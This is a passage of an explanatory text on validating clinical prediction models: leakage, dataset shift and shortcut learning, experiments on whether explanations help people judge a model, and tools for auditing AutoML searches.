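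The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

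Even a successful external validation can go out of date. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause, meaning that the patients had changed and the model no longer fitted them. Alternatively, the alerts may have been accurate, since many of these patients were very ill, but too frequent for a busy ward. Either way, only monitoring, done here by the nurses, could have caught the problem, because no COVID-19 patients existed when Epic developed the model.

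### How common leakage is

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews that found leakage and related errors in research using machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and identified 329 affected papers. Among the medical reviews, one found problems in 21 of 24 papers, another in 48 of 71, and a review of radiology in all 62.

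Some reviews did not state how many papers they had examined, so the total of 329 cannot be converted to a rate. In the 11 reviews that did, 297 of 487 papers had errors, or 61%. This is probably higher than the share in science as a whole, since people tend to review an area when they already suspect a problem. Still, 61% is too high for a reader to assume that a published score is free of leakage.

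Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression had leakage, and without it the complex models were not substantially better. None of these errors could be found by reading the papers. Finding them required auditing the code and data, which customers of a proprietary model usually cannot do.

### A better version, and two ways to score it

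Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

The updated sepsis model kept its high score when it was tested prospectively. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. In the test most relevant to the earlier leakage, which counted only the scores that came before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90.

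All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before the test. They were also already using its alerts, which may have influenced the diagnoses it was tested against. The researchers left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which the model needs to be reliable.

Despite the model's good AUC, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The threshold needed to do this varied from hospital to hospital, from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients, which is separate from any validation that regulators require.

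In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston. The hospitals had not adjusted the model, and staff could not see its scores. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 by another.

The usual evaluation method gives each hospital stay one score. For a patient with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for anyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. The method ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier in their stay. It also makes the model look more accurate because patients without sepsis had less time to reach a high score. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

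The other method checks every hour whether the model's highest score from the past two hours correctly predicts if sepsis will begin in the next eight. This is closer to what a nurse who receives an alert wants to know. By this method there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the usual method. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts muted later, correct ones.

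Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The difference may be partly due to the local adjustments. It is probably also because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged, so the model could not raise its score just by predicting more sepsis early in a stay, when it is more common. A hospital could learn little from comparing two sepsis models' AUCs without knowing how each developer calculated them.

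### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the models on new patients from both institutions and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

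| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources has a high AUC, 0.931, when tested on both together, but within each source it is no better at finding pneumonia than a network trained on that source alone. Its high score comes largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

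A network trained to tell the hospitals apart identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. Every training set they built had 10,000 patients from each source and the same total number of pneumonia cases. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

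External data exposed this fault, but scoring each hospital's patients separately would have exposed it with less work. The AUCs would have been 0.733 and 0.805 instead of 0.931. The AUC in Indiana was 0.815, so the model did no worse there than at either of these hospitals.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart perfectly. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

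### When external data contain the same shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the metal marker. Models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had many shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections also distinguished the diagnoses. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding.

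*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) retrained three such models on a popular open collection. Their accuracy on an external test set was between 35% and 43%. The researchers consistently found disk-shaped markers in images from one of the COVID-19 sources, and the non-COVID images included children's X-rays. The models could have used either feature as a shortcut.

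An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is absent from the new data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that the same shortcuts can occur in external data. The paper therefore recommends supplementing external tests with explanations of what a model relies on.

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A model can score well at detecting pneumothorax by finding the tube. It may also do well at other hospitals, since they use the same treatment, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they haven't yet received a drain.

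*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tests whether a model relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax. It groups images by whether they show a pneumothorax and whether they show a drain, then mixes the groups in different proportions to make several test sets. This requires no outside data, but someone has to suspect drains first and record which images show one. Otherwise, researchers can use clustering to look for unexpected groups of images.

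### Equal test scores, different results on a new camera

In these cases, a model could score well on the data by relying on the wrong thing. Models can also fail because of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call underspecification, which means that a pipeline can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but rely on different patterns. The near-tied models in the previous section gave different predictions for patients in the same dataset, whereas D'Amour and colleagues studied how such models behave when conditions change.

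Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting values. On an ordinary test set of 3,712 images, their AUCs were close together. On 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data, the AUCs varied more than the smaller number of images could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly accurate risk estimates for every familiar camera, but the accuracy of their estimates clearly differed for the new one.

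The pattern was stronger among the 50 models the researchers tested on ordinary photographs. These averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the normal images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

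The evidence from another medical example is weaker. Ten models for skin conditions differed in how well they performed on different skin types, but the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one type (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" recommends stress tests, which check a model under specific conditions that matter in use. A developer can score the model separately on different groups of patients, test it on images from a new camera, or alter one detail of a case and see whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. Testing with a new camera was needed to reveal the problem with the retinal models. An audit of the training code would not have found it, because the code was the same for all ten models.

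Underspecification is easier to fix than the asthma problem. A model could get the highest score on the pneumonia data only by treating asthma as a sign of lower risk, so avoiding that error means losing some test accuracy. Some of the retinal models did better than others on the new camera without scoring worse on the test, so a developer with a few hundred images from that camera could choose one of those.

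### Failures that get published

All these cases were published because someone found them worth reporting. The Epic model attracted attention because hundreds of hospitals used it, and the asthma rule is memorable because it is obviously dangerous. Researchers have less reason to write about a model that performed as expected elsewhere. Even Zech and colleagues, often cited for the failure of X-ray models, found a significantly lower score at other hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

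The meta-analysis of Epic's tools is less prone to this bias, because it also covers models that attracted less attention. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for its model of unplanned readmissions, and five external studies averaged 0.70, but three of the five had a serious risk of bias.

Developers who test their own models have an incentive to find that they work. *Development and validation of a nomogram for early prediction* describes a simple scoring chart for liver injury in sepsis patients. Its AUC was 0.918 on the test set and 0.884 among 424 patients at a different hospital, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This is better evidence than most models have, but the chart's developers ran the test themselves and used only one other hospital. They also excluded patients who died or left intensive care within a day, so the result doesn't cover some of the sickest people a doctor would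 want to assess.

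## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a model

A readable model exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia data, and experiments can test whether explanations work this well in general. If explanations produce warranted trust, people who see them should accept more of a model's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones than people who do not.

### One model, five explanations

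Suppose a heart model uses only two facts about a patient and gives these risks of heart disease:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No chest pain during exercise | 10% | 20% |
| Chest pain during exercise | 30% | 60% |

Suppose also that each of the four groups contains 100 patients, the risks are accurate, and the model labels a patient as sick if the risk is above 50%. The model then labels 75% of the patients correctly.

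Feature importance by shuffling measures how much the score drops when software shuffles one feature's values among the patients, which breaks the link between that feature and the diagnosis. Shuffling chest pain lowers the accuracy from 75% to 65% on average, so its importance is 10 points. Shuffling blood pressure lowers it to 67.5%, so its importance is 7.5 points.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The software sets chest pain to "no" for all 400 patients and averages the predictions, which gives 15%, then sets it to "yes", which gives 45%. In general, for a model $f$ and feature $j$ at the value $x$, it computes

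$$\hat{f}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, \mathbf{x}_{i,-j}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i,-j}$ stands for patient $i$'s other features. The average effect of 30 points hides the fact that chest pain adds 20 points for people with normal blood pressure and 40 for people with high blood pressure.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple surrogate model around a single case. It generates variants of the case, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple formula, giving more weight to the closest variants. For example, a model might predict a 60% risk for a patient with both chest pain and high blood pressure, 20% without the chest pain, and 30% with chest pain but normal blood pressure. A surrogate fitted to these three predictions credits chest pain with 40 percentage points and high blood pressure with 30, but it would also predict a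 risk of −10% for someone with neither. If all four combinations counted equally, the credits would be 30 and 20, so the explanation depends on how the variants are weighted, a setting that the user may never see.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The same patient's predicted risk is 60%, which is 30 points above the average of 30%. If chest pain is considered first, it raises the expected risk from 30% to 45%, and blood pressure then raises it to 60%. If blood pressure is considered first, it raises the expected risk to 40%, and chest pain then raises it to 60%. Averaging each feature's increase over the two orders gives 17.5 points for chest pain and 12.5 for blood pressure, which add up to the 30-point gap.

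A global surrogate imitates the whole model. Software can train a small decision tree on the model's predictions instead of on the diagnoses. A tree that asks only about chest pain would predict 15% or 45%. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the model, is often measured as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(\mathbf{x}_i) - g(\mathbf{x}_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(\mathbf{x}_i) - \bar{f})^2} = 1 - \frac{500}{1400} \approx 0.64,$$

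where $g$ is the tree, $\bar{f}$ is the model's average prediction, and the sums here take one patient from each group. Asking people with chest pain about their blood pressure as well raises the fidelity to 0.96. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, so a faithful surrogate of a bad model is also bad.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while for others the model was a black box. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

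In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They were also more confident in their model than people with the eight-feature black box were in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow their model's predictions any more closely than the black-box group did, even though they would have done better on typical apartments by following them exactly.

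The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices typical of the whole country, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, people in both groups stayed about equally close to the model's price.

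Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants focused so much on the coefficients that they overlooked the unusual apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer made a difference. In a fourth, half of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment was unusual. As before, people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the model's error, but only if they had not been warned.

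The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, and a physician might be more attentive. Still, the experiments suggest two simple additions to an AutoML tool: asking for the user's own judgement first, and flagging cases unlike those in the training data.

### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people a stronger reason to catch the AI's errors. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they could not earn the bonus by accepting every answer.

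A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer. For beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, people who saw the answer and confidence 89%, and people who also saw the highlighted words 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

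The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Tang and Bosch found the same pattern with readable features in predictions about students. For book reviews, people who saw an explanation were instead about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them made participants more careful.

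Earlier experiments often found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that in those experiments the AI alone would have done better than people and the AI together. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose people accept the AI's answer in a share $a$ of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the person with probability $h$, their joint accuracy is

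$$a\,p + (1-a)\,h.$$

An explanation that carries no useful information but raises $a$ by 10 percentage points changes the accuracy by $0.1 \times (p-h)$. The gain is 3.6 points in the hotel experiment and 0.2 points with the beer reviews. A merely persuasive explanation can therefore look helpful in an experiment with a highly accurate AI, so results need to be split by whether the AI was right.

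### Heatmaps that pointed at bones

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half the clinicians saw only the models' predictions, while the others also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction.

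The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. Predictions from the normal models raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps may therefore have given some protection against the biased models, but the difference of about 2 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even a 7.2-point improvement would not offset the 11.3-point drop.

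A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what information the model used from them. A clinician who sees coloured bones has to work out that the model may be estimating age, or else assume that the colouring is imprecise. Each clinician also saw only three predictions from biased models, which gave them few examples from which to notice a pattern.

### Newer trials and meta-analyses

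In several trials with clinicians, the model's prediction improved their decisions and the explanation added little. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation too (*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*). The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with the same three steps and, judging by its published statistics, about 27 participants.

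| Study | Alone | With the prediction | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

The explanations produced no significant gain in any of these trials, though ten clinicians are too few to rule out a useful gain. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the ultrasound study, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their trust in the model did not rise. One said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

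Two larger studies had similar results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that the AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 109 clinicians from 66.2% to 72.3%, and that explanations brought no significant further gain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for simulated cases. A list of important features influenced them no more than the AI's suggestion alone. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. In the ultrasound study, which had only ten participants, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful did tend to improve. It seems risky to judge an explanation by asking users whether it helped.

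Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on explainable AI ("XAI"). Across 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better on average when a model's predictions came with explanations than when they didn't. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. It made no significant difference whether explanations listed important features, showed similar examples or described what would change the prediction.

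In *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The results seem more favourable to explanations, because people working with AI beat people working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. But this comparison does not separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the AI's answer, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. In the smaller set of results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

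The link between explanations and stated trust is clearer, though modest. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any prediction. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained an AI's decisions. Text from a language model raised their ratings of understanding and trust, and the rise in understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. However, people can feel they understand a model and still be wrong about it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when a language model explained its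 predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

### A heatmap that workers could check

Explanations clearly helped in a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked workers there to find defects in pictures of electronic products. Every worker saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had located a possible defect. Each worker inspected 200 images, for a total of 9,600 assessments.

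The workers' balanced accuracy, which weights faultless and defective products equally, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled more of the wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%), as they should if explanations produce warranted trust. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI did alone, and the heatmap group took no longer than the other group.

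Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason. Radiologists who saw them followed the model's correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled its wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). They found the same share of lesions as the other radiologists, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

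The tasks probably explain the difference. A factory worker can compare the highlighted component with the picture of a faultless product and see whether something is missing. A radiologist shown a highlighted shadow still has to do the difficult part, which is deciding whether it is a lesion. The factory heatmap made a prediction easy to verify, but a list of important features usually gives people nothing comparable to check.

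Other medical evidence is mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect advice. Those who were also given explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that explanations often raised trust in very effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though not in every study. Some studies with positive results could not show whether explanations also led people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, tested only correct advice, so any explanation that made people follow advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

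### Explanations that mislead

The explanations so far have mostly described the model accurately, but a surrogate can be wrong about the model. In the heart example, the tree that uses only chest pain never predicts a risk above 50%, so it misses every patient the model labels as sick. It still agrees with the model's sick-or-healthy labels for 75% of patients. A user who sees "75% fidelity" might reasonably trust this tree, although it leaves out the combination of symptoms that matters most. Fidelity is more useful if the software also reports it separately for the patients the model labels as sick.

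Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. For the patient with both risk factors, the local surrogate assigns 40 points to chest pain, and the Shapley value assigns 17.5. Both calculations are correct. The surrogate shows what would change if the pain were absent, while the Shapley value divides the difference from an average patient among the features. With dozens of correlated features, methods may rank different features as the most important. A physician who doesn't know what each method computes could mistake the disagreement for a fault in the model, or could prefer the explanation that agrees with medical opinion.

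With AutoML, the explanation also depends on which near-tied candidate happens to rank first. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) examined this in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, using 35 datasets where the task is to predict a number. They let the AutoML tool H2O search for up to six minutes on each dataset, then took every model whose error was at most 5% higher than the best model's, a group known as a Rashomon set. They averaged these models' partial dependence plots into what they call a Rashomon partial dependence profile, and repeatedly resampled the models to put a confidence interval around it. Coverage is the share of the best model's curve that lies inside this interval.

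The differences can be large. On a dataset about forest fires, 21 of the 22 models were nearly tied. The best model's curve fell slightly as temperature rose, while the average curve rose clearly, and only 30% of the best model's curve lay within the interval. Someone who looked only at the best model would misunderstand what most of the nearly tied models had learned. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, by contrast, 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay within the interval.

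In six datasets, no other model was nearly tied with the best one. Coverage was below 70% in 15 of the other 29 datasets, and tended to be lower where a larger share of the models were nearly tied (correlation −0.53).

Coverage can be low even when the models don't seriously disagree. The interval describes uncertainty about the average curve, so it narrows as the number of models grows. If the curves of 21 models were normally distributed around their average, a typical model would lie inside a 95% interval only about a third of the time. With two models, the interval usually stretches from one curve to the other, so it contains both. Four of the five datasets with two near-tied models had 100% coverage, and the fifth had 96%. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how coverage is measured. In the forest fire example, the opposite slopes of the two curves are better evidence of disagreement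 than the 30% coverage.

Cavus and colleagues did not test their plots on users. A plot that shows the curves of all the near-tied models might make people suitably cautious, or it might overload them, as the coefficients overloaded participants in the apartment experiments.

### Searching only among readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed avoiding black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation that doesn't match the black box perfectly is wrong about some cases, and users may not know which, while a perfect match could be used as the model itself. An AutoML tool could follow her advice by searching only among short decision trees, scoring charts and additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

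Such models may be less accurate, but the loss can be small. In the heart example, an additive model without an interaction would predict 5%, 25%, 35% and 55% instead of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and adding the interaction would make it exact. On the pneumonia data, the readable model, which allowed interactions, did slightly better than random forests. The two-feature apartment model was nearly as accurate as the one with eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models matched complex ones.

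These examples don't establish a general rule. Logistic regression did much worse than neural networks in the original pneumonia project, so the result depends heavily on which readable models are tried. Readable models are even harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a physician. The ultrasound model in Nicolson and colleagues' study was built to be readable by comparing parts of images, but some clinicians found its explanations confusing.

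An AutoML user can measure how much accuracy is lost by using only readable models. The user runs one search with all models and another with only readable ones, then compares the best model from each on the same unused cases. With 61 test patients, a difference of a few points would be indistinguishable from chance. The user would then have little evidence that the black box is better, and may as well take the readable model.

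Another objection is that explaining the model can leave the rest of the pipeline opaque. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that most explanation methods cover a model's output and neglect the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process and the model's quality. Several of them work for JADBio, which sells AutoML software, so they have a commercial interest in broader explanations, but their criticism is correct. A three-question decision tree is no use to a physician if one question concerns an automatically constructed feature that nobody can interpret. The tree also doesn't show how the software filled in missing blood pressure readings or how many other trees it tried.

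Rudin's proposal solves the problem of fidelity, because the explanation is the model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice a mistake. The participants who overlooked the extra bathrooms were looking at a readable model with only two features.

### Auditing a model or judging one prediction

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's prediction for an individual patient. Atf and Lewis summarise this view with the phrase "a false hope". On this view, explanations are better suited to audits, in which developers or inspectors look for faults across many cases, and hospitals should rely on careful validation to decide whether a model is safe to use.

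*To explain or not to explain?*, a paper about clinical decision support, sets out the arguments that health professionals may care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about how it was produced, and that they may mistake a correlation for a cause. If an explanation shows that a treatment lowered a patient's predicted risk, a doctor may conclude that the treatment works, although the model has learned only which patients tend to receive it.

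Most of the trials with clinicians support the doubts about explanations of single predictions. The Siemens experiment is the best evidence against those doubts, because it shows that explanations can help with individual decisions when people can quickly check them against what they see. Some medical tasks meet this condition, such as confirming a fracture that a heatmap has located, though that use would need its own trial.

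Another reply is that validation cannot replace explanation, since it would probably have missed the asthma error. But the researchers found that error by reading a whole model before anyone used it, which is the kind of audit Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, so the case supports both sides.

An auditor can look at explanations across many cases, which a busy clinician cannot. A heatmap that colours the bones in one X-ray may just look imprecise, but if this happens in most of 200 X-rays from elderly patients, it suggests that the model is estimating age. Auditors can also change one feature at a time and compare groups of patients.

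There is less experimental evidence on whether explanations help with audits than with single decisions, and some of it is discouraging. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations, and other research in which many heatmap methods produced explanations that did not depend on the model being explained. An auditor can test for this second problem by replacing the trained model with one whose weights are random. If the heatmap hardly changes, it is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

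## Methods for checking how the search was done

An auditor can also examine the search that produced a model. This is separate from checking the model itself, because a buggy search can still return a good model, and a leak in the data can make a correct search return a bad one. A sound search is only evidence that the software found about the best model it could, given its data, its search space and the score it was set to maximise.

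In the heart disease example, where a search tried 200 of 45,000 candidates, an auditor would want to know:

- whether the search space was suitable, for instance whether it included any model a physician could read
- whether the 200 candidates covered that space or left large parts of it untouched
- whether the search had converged, meaning that it had settled on a good region and more time would have brought little improvement
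- whether the code follows the search procedure its developers describe
- which settings produced the gain over the default model.

### Three displays in XAutoML

XAutoML, an inspection tool built by Zöller and colleagues, draws all the pipelines from a search as a single graph. Suppose two pipelines both fill in missing values and rescale the columns, but one ends in a random forest and the other in a support-vector machine. The software assigns a penalty to every match between a step in one pipeline and a step in the other, and to leaving a step unmatched, then finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. Each matched pair becomes one node, and each unmatched step gets its own. The resulting graph has two shared steps, then splits into two classifiers. The software adds the other pipelines in the same way, in the order the search tried them, and users can replay how the graph grew.

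The replay shows what kind of search the system ran. Some systems keep one pipeline structure and tune only its settings. Others follow a template, such as imputation, scaling and classifier, and vary the algorithm at each step. The most flexible systems also change the number and order of steps. The graph can reveal a mistake in the set-up, such as a neural network in a search that was meant to try only readable models, but it can't show what the search space left out.

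A second display, the sampling history, plots the values tried for one hyperparameter against time, with darker points for better candidates. Random search produces an even cloud of points. Bayesian optimisation should start with a cloud that later narrows to a band, so a cloud that never narrows suggests a fault.

The third display is a map of the whole search, on which similar candidates lie close together. The distance between two candidates $\lambda'$ and $\lambda''$ is the sum of their differences on each hyperparameter $i$:

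$$d(\lambda',\lambda'')=\sum_i d_i, \qquad d_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{|\lambda'_i-\lambda''_i|}{(\max_i-\min_i)\,\delta_i} & \text{for numbers}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\delta_i}\text{ if the values differ, otherwise }0 & \text{for categories}\end{cases}$$

Here $\max_i$ and $\min_i$ are the limits of the hyperparameter's range, and $\delta_i$ is its depth in the tree-shaped search space. Suppose the choice of classifier is at depth 1, and the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest, which ranges from 1 to 21, is at depth 2. Two random forests with maximum depths of 5 and 15 are then 10 / (20 × 2) = 0.25 apart. A random forest and a support-vector machine with no other differences are 1 apart.

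The software then places the candidates on a flat map so that the distances between them match these numbers as closely as possible. It also adds artificial candidates at the corners of the search space to mark its limits. It skips this step if there are too many hyperparameters, since ten numerical ones already give 1,024 corners.

Scattered candidates suggest that a search stopped too early, as with Bob, the imagined consultant. Clusters form as the software returns to regions that scored well. Zöller and colleagues suggest that once new candidates only join existing clusters, a longer search probably won't help much. This doesn't work for random search, which never forms clusters. Clusters can also form in a mediocre region, or in one that got good validation scores by luck. A stronger check is to repeat the search from a different random start and see whether it settles in the same place,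 although this doubles the computation.

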